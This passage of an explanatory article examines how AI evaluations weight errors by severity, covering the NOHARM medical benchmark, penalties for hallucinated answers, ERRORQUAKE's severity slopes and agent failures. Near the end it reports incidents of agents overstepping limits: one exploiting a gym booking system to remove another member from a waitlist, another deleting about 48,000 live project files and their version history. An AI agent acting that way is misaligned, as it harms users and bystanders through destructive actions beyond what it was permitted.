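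To list what a doctor might plausibly do in each case, the researchers asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate suggestions, merged the duplicates and had physicians review what remained. This produced 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians independently rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9.

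| Rating | Judgement of the action | Error | Possible harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | | | |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

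A single rating determines both the type of error and its severity. Leaving out an appropriate action is an error of omission, and recommending an inappropriate one is an error of commission. If two antibiotics would work equally well, a model is not penalized for naming only one.

An error counts as severe only if all three raters grade it as severe. If two of them give an action a 9 and the third gives it an 8, omitting that action counts as a moderate error, and the error's weight falls from 24 to 8. Averaging the three raters' weights would give 18.7. The rule keeps the estimated number of severe errors cautious, but a one-point difference from one rater can cut an error's weight by two thirds.

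### Scoring a plan by hand

The main score is a weighted version of F1. With w as the weight of an action:

Weighted precision = Σ w (appropriate actions recommended) / Σ w (all listed actions recommended)

Weighted recall = Σ w (appropriate actions recommended) / Σ w (all appropriate actions)

Weighted F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Errors of commission lower precision, and errors of omission lower recall. Suppose a 58-year-old man feels tired and a blood test shows he lacks iron. The table lists two plans and six possible actions, with invented ratings for the actions.

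| Action | Error if the plan gets it wrong | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy to look for a bleeding tumour | Severe omission | 24 | No | Yes |
| Iron tablets | Moderate omission | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Test for coeliac disease | Moderate omission | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat blood test in a month | Mild omission | 1 | Yes | No |
| Questions about diet | Mild omission | 1 | Yes | No |
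| Vitamin B12 injections | Mild commission | 1 | No | Yes |

Plan A contains four of the five appropriate actions and nothing inappropriate. Its weighted precision is 1 (18/18), but its weighted recall is 0.43 (18/42) because it leaves out the colonoscopy. Plan B makes three mistakes, all of them mild. Its weighted precision is 0.98 (40/41) and its weighted recall is 0.95 (40/42).

| Weights (mild : moderate : severe) | F1 of plan A | F1 of plan B |
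|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 1 : 2 : 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 1 : 8 : 24 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

If errors are counted equally, the plan that could miss a cancer comes out ahead. But weights of 1:2:3 are enough to put plan B ahead, so anyone who accepts the ratings can prefer plan B without believing that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

The formula also always penalizes an omission more than a commission of equal weight, because an omission removes a correct action from the numerator. A plan that has all five appropriate actions except the colonoscopy has an F1 of 0.60. A plan that has all five and adds an inappropriate action of the same weight, 24, has a precision of 42/66, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.78. The raters put the two errors on a symmetrical scale, so the extra penalty comes from the choice of F1 and has no medical basis.

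### Most severe errors are omissions

Wu and colleagues' main comparison covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained at least one error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing in every case could have caused severe harm in 37% of them.

The last figure implies that about 37 of the 100 cases include an action that all three raters considered severe to leave out, because a doctor who does nothing can make only errors of omission. In the other 63, no omission could count as severe. Since most severe errors were omissions, the worst system may have made a severe omission in up to two thirds of the cases where one was possible, which is much less reassuring than 24.6%.

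Across all the systems, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, so an evaluator who checked only whether a model's statements were correct would have missed most of the dangerous answers. Recall was also lower than precision for nearly every model.

This result comes partly from how the test works. A language model compares each answer with the list of actions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may record an omission when an answer implies an action without stating it. Its matches for individual actions were close to those of physicians (a kappa above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the researchers still call the attribution of severe harm "inherently noisy". The test can also miss errors of commission, because precision covers only recommendations that match a listed action. A dangerous idea that none of the eight models had suggested would not lower the score.

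When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. This suggests that some of the general models' omissions came from answering briefly by default rather than from a lack of knowledge. Under every prompt, the clinical tools as a group still did better than the four best general models.

Heavy weights on omissions encourage long plans. Suppose an action might be essential, in which case omitting it has a weight of 24, or slightly harmful, in which case recommending it has a weight of 1. Under Elkan's threshold rule, a model that minimises the weighted sum of errors should recommend the action once the probability that it is essential passes 1/25, or 4%. A doctor who followed that rule would order a great many tests. The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so the cost of an unneeded scan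 doesn't count, though many wasteful actions fall into the uncertain category.

The systems' ranking does not seem to depend on such padding. Wu and colleagues calculated F1 with and without a length penalty, using a prompt that asked for concise answers, and the two rankings correlated above 0.99.

The finding may not apply widely, because the cases are mostly puzzling but non-urgent problems from outpatient care, and omissions may matter more or less elsewhere. *IatroBench* (2026) grades harm from omissions from 0 to 4, and its scores suggest that which model does better can depend on the subject. Its scores for ten scenarios labelled "Golden Hour", the period when emergency treatment helps most, average 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 1.0 for DeepSeek. For nine scenarios on harm reduction, which means making risky behaviour safer without requiring people to stop, GPT-5.2 averages 1.8 and DeepSeek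 0.7. These averages are rough, because many of the scores come from a single response.

### Where 1:8:24 comes from

Wu and colleagues chose their weights with a grid search. They tried many combinations, ranked the models under each one and compared that ranking with those from neighbouring combinations. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, and picked the lowest weights for which tau reached 0.95. At that value, 97.5% of pairs keep their order, so with 24 systems about seven of the 276 pairs would swap.

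This procedure shows that a small change in the weights would hardly affect the ranking. It provides no evidence that one severe error does as much harm as three moderate or 24 mild ones. Freitag and colleagues used a similar criterion for translation errors, but they also checked that their weights reproduced professional translators' overall ratings.

Rankings also tend to become more stable as weights rise, whether or not the weights are right. One step on the grid is a smaller relative change at higher weights, since going from 2 to 3 raises a weight by half and going from 8 to 9 raises it by only an eighth. Once severe errors dominate the score, increasing their weight further has little effect. Choosing weights for stability therefore tends to rule out low weights, even if they match the harm to patients better.

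The 2025 version of the benchmark used weights of 1:5:25 in a different score, which set a case's safety to zero after a single severe error. Suppose one plan contains a severe error and another contains four moderate ones. The plan with the severe error is worse under the old weights, 25 to 20, but the plan with four moderate errors is worse under the new weights, 32 to 24. The new weights came from a new analysis of rankings, without new measurements of patient outcomes.

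### Do the weights change which model looks best?

The sensitivity analysis compares neighbouring sets of weights, so it doesn't directly compare 1:8:24 with equal counting. But if the ranking had stayed the same from 1:1:1 upwards, low weights would have been stable enough, and the researchers would have chosen them. The order of at least some models must therefore change as the weights rise. Those models could all have nearly the same score, as with Ceccarelli and Montecchi's detectors.

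Which system is best may not depend on the exact weights. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that its clinical tool, LiSA, had both the highest weighted F1 (86.15%) and the lowest rate of severe errors (2.9%). The severe-error rate is the more extreme form of weighting because it ignores mild and moderate errors. AMBOSS has a commercial interest in this result, though the severe-error figure matches the lowest one in Wu and colleagues' study.

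Its lead over the other clinical tools is uncertain, however. If a system that fails on a case also tends to fail on variants of that case, the test provides little more information than the original 100 cases, and the standard error on the 2.9% rate is about 1.7 percentage points. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe-error rates among the four clinical tools, so a hospital could treat them as tied and choose by price or convenience.

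The 2025 version reported several scores, including restraint and safety. Restraint was the share of recommended actions that were appropriate rather than uncertain, counting every action equally. Safety used the 1:5:25 weights. Across 176 models and combinations of models, safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. OpenAI's models tended to be restrained at the expense of safety, so ranking models by restraint would have overrated them. But the two scores also count different errors, so the weights alone don't explain the disagreement.

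### What the raters agreed on

Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. Scores within two points of each other count as agreement, so ratings of 7, 8 and 9 agree even though they correspond to weights of 1, 8 and 24. The result is therefore good evidence that specialists mostly agree on whether a doctor should do something, but much weaker evidence that they agree on how bad it would be to leave it out.

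By a stricter measure, all three raters agreed, or one differed from the other two by a single point, in 84% of cases. Grades one point apart can still differ in weight by a factor of three or eight. The physicians' judgements also reflect practice at academic medical centres, and a rural doctor hours from the nearest scanner might grade some omissions differently.

The top grade also covers a broad range of harm because NOHARM has no separate level for death. Omitting an action that could save the patient's life has the same weight as omitting one that could prevent a serious but survivable injury. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) replaces the physicians with a jury of language models, which makes grading cheaper, but the jury's grades need to be checked against people's, as Sun and colleagues did for image descriptions.

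### Potential harm and harm to patients

The weights reflect how severe a possible harm is but have no separate term for its probability. Raters consider expected benefits and harms when they decide whether an action is appropriate, but the grade they then give describes how bad the harm could be. Suppose one in 20 men like the one in the example has a tumour. Omitting the colonoscopy could then do severe harm in 5% of cases, while omitting an urgent treatment might do severe harm in nearly all cases. Both omissions have a weight of 24 if the raters agree on the grade.

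If the man returns a month later and is still anaemic, his doctor may also correct the omission by ordering the colonoscopy then. NOHARM has no equivalent of the controllability rating in ISO 26262, and its rates assume that the doctor follows the model's plan exactly.

Wu and colleagues also tested how doctors use a model's advice, in a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Access to AI improved their weighted F1, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out valuable recommendations that the model had made, though they also included appropriate actions that it had missed. A plan that added all of the model's recommendations to the doctor's own would have scored higher than either the doctor's or the model's plan alone.

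The study shows that a doctor can fill in a model's omissions but can also discard its good advice, so the harm rate of a model working alone doesn't determine the harm rate of a doctor who uses it. But the study graded the physicians' plans with the same list of actions and the same weights, and no patient was treated according to those plans, so the link between a higher score and better health is still an assumption.

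### Points for each criterion

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, weights a wider range of qualities. Physicians write criteria for each conversation and give each one between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria the response meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible points. A criterion can concern an emergency referral or how clearly the response explains something.

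The points reflect how much a criterion matters to the quality of a response rather than how much harm a patient could suffer. They also have a narrower range, since the most important criterion can count at most ten times as much as one worth a single point. Several minor criteria can add up to more than a vital one. But a physician can set the points for each case, while NOHARM gives every severe error the same weight.

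The choice between such tests can affect which products look best. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which general models did better on popular medical benchmarks than specialist tools such as OpenEvidence. The company behind OpenEvidence objected that other models had already seen common benchmark questions, and that HealthBench largely rewards "arbitrary/subjective stylistic choices". The company has an interest in saying so, but NOHARM, which also tested OpenEvidence, found that clinical tools outperformed general models. The tests differ in their questions, prompts and product versions, so we would have to score the same answers both ways to know whether the weights caused the reversal.

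### Repeating a doctor's mistakes

NOHARM combines three levels of harm into one score. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) instead reports each level of harm separately. The researchers gave language models 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The notes recommended next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them harmful. Clinicians graded each harmful step as mild, moderate, severe or potentially fatal, and the researchers measured how often the models repeated it.

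| Model | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high reasoning) | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro repeated a smaller share of the errors than GPT-5 at every severity level, so a team can prefer it on this measure without choosing weights. Of the two older models, GPT-4o repeated slightly fewer of the mild and moderate errors and Llama repeated fewer of the severe ones, so their order depends on the weights and on the number of errors at each level.

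In 14 of the 21 model configurations that Lopez and colleagues tested, the share fell steadily as severity rose. A plain count of repeated errors would not show this difference and could overstate the danger from those models. However, the death-level figures probably depend on few recommendations. All the death-level figures in the table are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that there were about 27 recommendations at that level. If so, each one would change a model's figure by nearly 4 percentage points.

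The researchers also tested a simple filter, running each model 20 times and keeping only the harmful steps that it repeated in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all the models, the share of potentially fatal steps fell proportionally more, from 32.1% to 5.3%, than the share of mild ones, which fell from 58.4% to 21.8%.

But a filter like this can also remove good advice that a model gives in only some of its runs. If it removes the recommendation for the colonoscopy, a correct plan becomes one with a severe omission. A team using the filter would need to score the good advice it removes as well as the harmful advice it blocks, because NOHARM's results suggest that omissions are the larger danger.

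## Factual answers: the price of being wrong and the size of the mistake

In NOHARM, leaving out a necessary action can count as heavily as recommending a harmful one. Evaluators of factual answers often treat these two kinds of error differently. If a model abstains when asked for someone's birthday, the user gets no help, but an invented date may mislead them. The simplest way to weight this difference is to apply a fixed penalty to each wrong answer and none to abstaining. A wrong date still receives the same penalty as an invented court ruling, and distinguishing them requires grading the severity of each error.

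### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess can't lower the score. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points and abstaining still earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect this score from giving it:

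p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is positive if p > k / (1 + k), which is the decision threshold from cost-sensitive learning in another form. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, an evaluator sets t = k / (1 + k) and solves for k:

k = t / (1 − t)

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper lists 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, answering at 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

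*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0, so the expected score for answering is p − t. The two versions rank models identically at any one threshold, but their rankings can differ if an evaluator averages over several thresholds. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points in the first version and 0.9 in the second, so the first gives the strictest threshold far more influence on the average.

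Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they call this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They instead propose stating a threshold in each prompt, even an arbitrary one. They acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish between errors of different magnitudes.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a good model should answer as many questions correctly as possible while minimizing wrong answers.

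| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini answers 24% of questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, but o4-mini gets 75% wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, the two models tie when 24 − 75k = 22 − 26k, so k is 2/49, or about 0.04. Because the published percentages are rounded, the break-even penalty could be anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.06. gpt-5-thinking-mini is still the better choice for someone who thinks a wrong answer does only a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

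The break-even is so low because o4-mini gained almost nothing by guessing. Per 100 questions, it gave 51 more answers than the other model but only 2 more correct ones. Its extra answers are useful only to someone who wants an answer with a 4% chance of being correct.

OpenAI chose this pair to illustrate its argument, so the comparison doesn't show how often a penalty reverses a ranking. The better of two models may also not be good enough to use. With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51, so a program that always abstained would beat both with a score of 0. gpt-5-thinking-mini scores below 0 whenever the penalty is above 22/26, or about 0.85.

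Sometimes the size of the penalty doesn't change which model ranks higher. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were each right about 38.8% of the entities in the questions, but Llama was wrong about 30.0% and Gemma about 58.7%, so Llama ranks higher under any penalty for wrong answers above zero. A model can also lower its score by declining too often. On the same benchmark, GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions and missed a point for each one it could have answered correctly.

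### Model rankings in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark with a fixed penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search tools, after an instruction to answer only if they are confident. The score is

Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

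This is a penalty of 1, so answering pays above 50% confidence. Partially correct answers and abstentions earn nothing.

At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy (39%), but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score (4.8) with an accuracy of 36%. The published figures imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Claude on 31%. The two would tie if each wrong answer subtracted 3/18, or about 0.17, of what a correct answer added. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues note.

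Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out the questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, different models led on accuracy and on net score.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

The percentages for Gemini are calculated from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate. Of the questions Gemini did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer on 11%, which is its hallucination rate. If it was right on c% of all the questions, it was therefore wrong on 0.11 × (100 − c)%. The net score is the difference between these two percentages, so Gemini was right on 58.6% of the questions and wrong on 4.6%.

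The break-even penalty is 9.4/17.4, or about 0.5, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 35%. Sensible users could disagree about which of these two models to choose, unlike with the SimpleQA pair. Someone who can check an answer in seconds may prefer Claude, because about a third of its additional answers are right, but anyone who will act on the answers without checking them should prefer Gemini.

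A higher penalty might favour a third model. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%) but wasn't among the top three by net score, so its net score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 48%. It would overtake Gemini 4 Carbon only at a penalty of roughly 4 or more. That isn't extreme, since *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 for systems that look up documents before answering, on the grounds that a company's assistant should answer only if it is at least 80% confident.

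The most accurate model sometimes also has the highest net score. Earlier in 2026, Claude Fable 5 led on both, with 65% accuracy and a net score of 43, according to Artificial Analysis. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at that time (1%), presumably because it declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know. A team that chose a model by hallucination rate alone could end up with one that hardly answers.

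Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, doesn't use the net score. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Gemini 4 Carbon still beats Claude Fable 5.1 on this part of the index, by about 10.3 points to 8.4 out of 15, but combining the two measures this way has an odd side effect.

Suppose that, in every 100 questions, Claude correctly answered one that it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 22 wrong answers would now be out of 31 questions not answered correctly instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, subtracting 0.11 points. The model would give more correct answers and no more wrong ones, yet its index would stay about the same or fall, while its net score would rise by 1.

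### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues suggest that stating the threshold could make disputes about the penalty less important. A model that abstained more as the threshold rose might be the best choice at every threshold, so nobody would have to agree on one.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models do this. Twelve versions of four open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training, answered 1,000 factual questions under a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a program that always abstained.

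The wording of the prompt affected how often the models abstained far more than the threshold did. On half of the questions, Moon also added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made models abstain slightly less often, although the rule requires them to abstain more often.

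Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was correct, so it only had to compare that number with the threshold. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Larger models may do better. Moon reports that the four frontier models in a later study by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Until models follow the threshold reliably, an evaluator still has to choose a penalty, and a high abstention rate may only reflect how the prompt presented the option to abstain. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* avoids this problem by not telling systems about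 the penalty, so it measures how often they decline by default.

A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, as Elkan recommended for classifiers. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, adjusted the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and discarded answers that fell below the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold can never lead to more answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the method clearly beat the line offering "I abstain". But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and used it on another, the method did worse than that line at 0.75. It depends on probabilities that are accurate for the questions users ask.

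### Grading errors from 0 to 4

A penalty for wrong answers separates them from abstentions, but it doesn't separate serious errors from trivial ones. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tries to measure how serious errors are, using 10,000 questions in eight domains, including law, biology and finance. A language model wrote the questions, and the hardest include traps meant to provoke invented answers. Other language models graded every answer from 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in steps of 0.5.

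| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | |
| 1 | Minor imprecision | Wrong middle name |
| 2 | Moderate error | Wrong year for a major event |
| 3 | Major error | Wrong law cited in a legal answer |
| 4 | Major fabrication | Invented court case |

The grades describe how wrong and misleading an answer is. An invented court case gets a 4 whether the user is a lawyer preparing a filing or someone settling a bet, so a weight based on consequences must also account for how the answer is used.

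Wang summarises each model's grades with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − b × m

N(M ≥ m) is the number of errors with a severity M of at least m. The constant a sets the overall number of errors, and the slope b sets how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Each additional point of severity divides N by 10ᵇ. If b is 1 and a model makes 1,000 errors graded 1 or higher, it should make 100 graded 2 or higher and 10 graded 3 or higher. With a smaller b, a larger share of the errors is severe.

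To estimate b, Wang takes all errors at or above a cutoff and calculates

b = 0.434 / (average grade − cutoff + 0.25)

The number 0.434 is the base-10 logarithm of e, and 0.25 is half the step between grades. For example, if the errors graded 2.5 or higher average 2.64, b is 0.434/(2.64 − 2.5 + 0.25), or about 1.1. The cutoff differs between models because a program sets it at the point above which each model's grades best fit a straight line.

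### Two models with the same error rate

The main example in *ERRORQUAKE* compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with Ministral-14B. Both have an error rate of 0.586, but the slope is 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. Wang concludes that the error rate does not show an important difference between the two models.

The slopes imply that DeepSeek makes about 15 times as many severe errors (those graded 3 or higher) as Ministral. The mildest error has a grade of 0.5, so an error graded 3 is 2.5 points worse. The share of errors graded 3 or higher should therefore be 10^(−0.655 × 2.5), or 2.3%, for DeepSeek and 10^(−1.122 × 2.5), or 0.16%, for Ministral. Per million answers, that is about 13,500 severe errors for DeepSeek and 900 for Ministral.

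Wang also publishes the rates that the graders actually found, which show no such gap.

| Errors per million answers | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1.5 or higher | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| Grade 2 or higher | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| Grade 2.5 or higher | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| Grade 3 or higher | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Grade 3.5 or higher | 501 | 752 |
| Grade 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ministral made more errors than DeepSeek at minimum grades of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the two models made the same number graded 3 or higher. A team that used the slope to avoid severe errors would choose Ministral, but the observed rates favour DeepSeek. The rates come from about 4,000 answers per model, so 4,260 errors per million represents only 17 answers.

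The slopes differ because they start at different cutoffs. In the full run of 10,000 questions, the cutoff is 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. DeepSeek's slope therefore covers all its errors, while Ministral's covers only the worst few per cent. Applying the formula to the published rates shows the effect of giving both models the same cutoff. The first row uses Wang's own values and assumes that DeepSeek's cutoff was also 0.5 in the smaller run.

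| Shared cutoff | b for DeepSeek-V3.2 | b for Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.28 |

DeepSeek has the smaller slope only at a cutoff of 2.5, and the gap there is 0.19 instead of 0.47. With 44 and 73 errors above that cutoff, 0.19 is about one standard error, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

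### How much the slope depends on the method

The same problem affects the other models. In the full run, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-2-27B have the two smallest slopes and are also the only two models with a cutoff of 0.5. Wang compared the slopes with a direct measure of severe errors, the number graded 3 or higher divided by the number graded 1 or higher. The rank correlation across the 21 models was only 0.13. It would be strongly negative if a smaller slope reliably meant a larger share of severe errors.

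Wang set criteria for several robustness checks in advance and reports the failures. One check required the ranking of models by slope to stay nearly the same on a coarser scale, with a rank correlation above 0.85. The correlation was 0.43 with seven grades instead of nine, and 0.16 with five. An evaluator therefore needs all nine grades, although people in a pilot study could reliably tell apart only six.

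The correlation between model size and slope changes sign depending on the cutoff. With a separate cutoff for each model, larger models tend to have smaller slopes (a rank correlation of −0.56 across 14 models), which Wang takes to mean that a higher proportion of their errors are catastrophic. With a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, the correlation is +0.84, and with 0.5 it is +0.79. Wang considers both patterns real, one for the most severe errors and one for errors in general. But size and cutoff are related in the full run, where five of the six models with a cutoff of 3 have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the cutoffs may account for much of the negative correlation.

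The observed rates also give little reason to think small models are safer. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B made about 63,000 and 53,000 errors graded 3 or higher per million, compared with about 3,000 for Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-4-Maverick.

### How far to trust the grades

Those rates suggest that the ranking can reverse when errors are weighted by severity. Gemma-3-4B had an error rate of 38.7%, against 59.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B, so Gemma ranks higher if all errors count equally. Per 1,000 answers, Gemma made about 63 severe errors (graded 3 or higher) and 324 milder ones, while Qwen made about 3 and 589. Qwen ranks higher if a severe error counts more than about 4.4 times as much as a milder one.

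However, part of this reversal could come from how the grades were combined. Two language models were supposed to grade each answer, and the final grade was usually their average. For several models, especially small ones, the second grader often failed to return a grade. Only 95 of the 4,000 answers from Phi-3.5-mini had two grades. An average is zero only if both graders find no mistake, so a missing grade lowers the error rate. It also leaves in place extreme grades that a second grade might have moderated. Both effects would make a small model appear to make fewer but worse errors.

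The graders often disagreed as well. Wang measures agreement by intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect, and reports 0.37 for a single grader and 0.55 for the average of two. Three people who graded 519 answers agreed more, with 0.66 for one person and 0.85 for the average of all three.

Language models also tended to grade too harshly. A person who checked 340 answers with a grade of 2 found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5, often because the answer was correct but hedged or rounded. In a pilot with 100 answers, the graders caught every major error that a person identified, but that person considered only 22% of the answers graded 3 or higher to be major errors. If the same share applied to DeepSeek and Ministral, a person would confirm about 4 of each model's 17 severe errors.

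The share of grades of 2 that were too high ranged from 15% to 55% across models, which is enough to change a ranking based on a few dozen severe errors. This is evidence against Wang's argument that harsh grading doesn't affect comparisons because it isn't specific to particular models.

Models can have equal error rates but different rates of severe error, and this can be shown without the slope. Wang also compared the rates of errors graded 3 or higher for pairs of models whose overall error rates differed by less than 5 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 58 pairs differed significantly. This is better evidence than the 31 pairs whose slopes differ, though it relies on the same graders. The paper also reports that 85 pairs have different slopes under what it calls human-consensus scores. But the rating study it describes had only about 35 answers from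 each of 15 models, far too few to estimate a slope for each of 21.

The people in that study also sorted errors by cause. Of the mildest errors, 71% came from recalling a fact incorrectly and none were fabrications, whereas fabrications made up 39% of the errors graded 2 to 4. Wang concludes that severe errors differ in kind from mild ones. That may be right, but the scale partly guarantees the result, because only invented information can receive the two highest grades.

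### Predicting severe errors from small ones

Severe errors are rare, so measuring their rate directly takes many answers. With 17 severe errors in about 4,000 answers, the 95% interval is about 2,700 to 6,800 per million, and finding no grade 4 errors doesn't mean that their risk is zero. If the slope were reliable, the number of mild errors would predict the number of severe ones, and a much smaller test would be enough.

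Wang tried this with criteria set in advance. For each model, Wang fitted the slope to errors on the two easiest levels of questions, then used it to predict how many errors on the two hardest levels would be graded 3 or higher.

| | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Models with a prediction within a factor of 1.5 | 65% | 19% |

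The prediction failed on both criteria. It was too low by more than a factor of 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models and never too high by that much. Counting errors graded 2.5 or higher improved the rank correlation to 0.64, but then only one model's prediction was within a factor of 1.5. A small test of this kind could help a team decide which models to examine first, but would lead the team to underestimate how often they fail.

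Wang reports that the slopes were similar on easy and hard questions, averaging 0.92 and 0.96, but that hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. In the formula, b stayed about the same while a rose. The size of that rise can't be predicted from results on easy questions.

The straight line can also fail when the difficulty stays the same. With a cutoff of 0.5, the slopes fitted to all the errors predict about 13,500 severe errors per million answers for DeepSeek and 27,000 for Ministral, three and six times the observed rates. The type of distribution that produces a straight line fit best for only four of the 21 models.

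So the line underestimated severe errors when the questions became harder and overestimated them for these two models when the questions stayed the same. A team that needs to know how often a model invents court rulings has to ask it enough hard legal questions and count the invented rulings.

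## Agents and safety tests: failures from trivial to catastrophic

An agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and send messages. An invented court ruling does harm only if somebody relies on it, but an agent can do harm directly, and the same mistake can be trivial or severe. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder. If the folder is a temporary copy, the user can restore it in a second. If it holds the only copy of a year's work, the loss is permanent. If it belongs to a customer, the loss falls on someone who never chose to use the agent.

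The severity of an agent's error depends on what the agent has permission to do, whether anyone can undo the error and whom it affects. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, illustrates the range. In one report, an agent exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waitlist. In another, an agent deleted about 48,000 live project files during a repair, along with the version history that programmers normally use to restore them.

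MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models classify AI incident reports, including by the severity of the harm. Evaluators can't use these reports to rank models and need tests instead, because nobody knows how many tasks each model completed without trouble, and few people report trivial failures.

### Grades for likelihood, severity and concern

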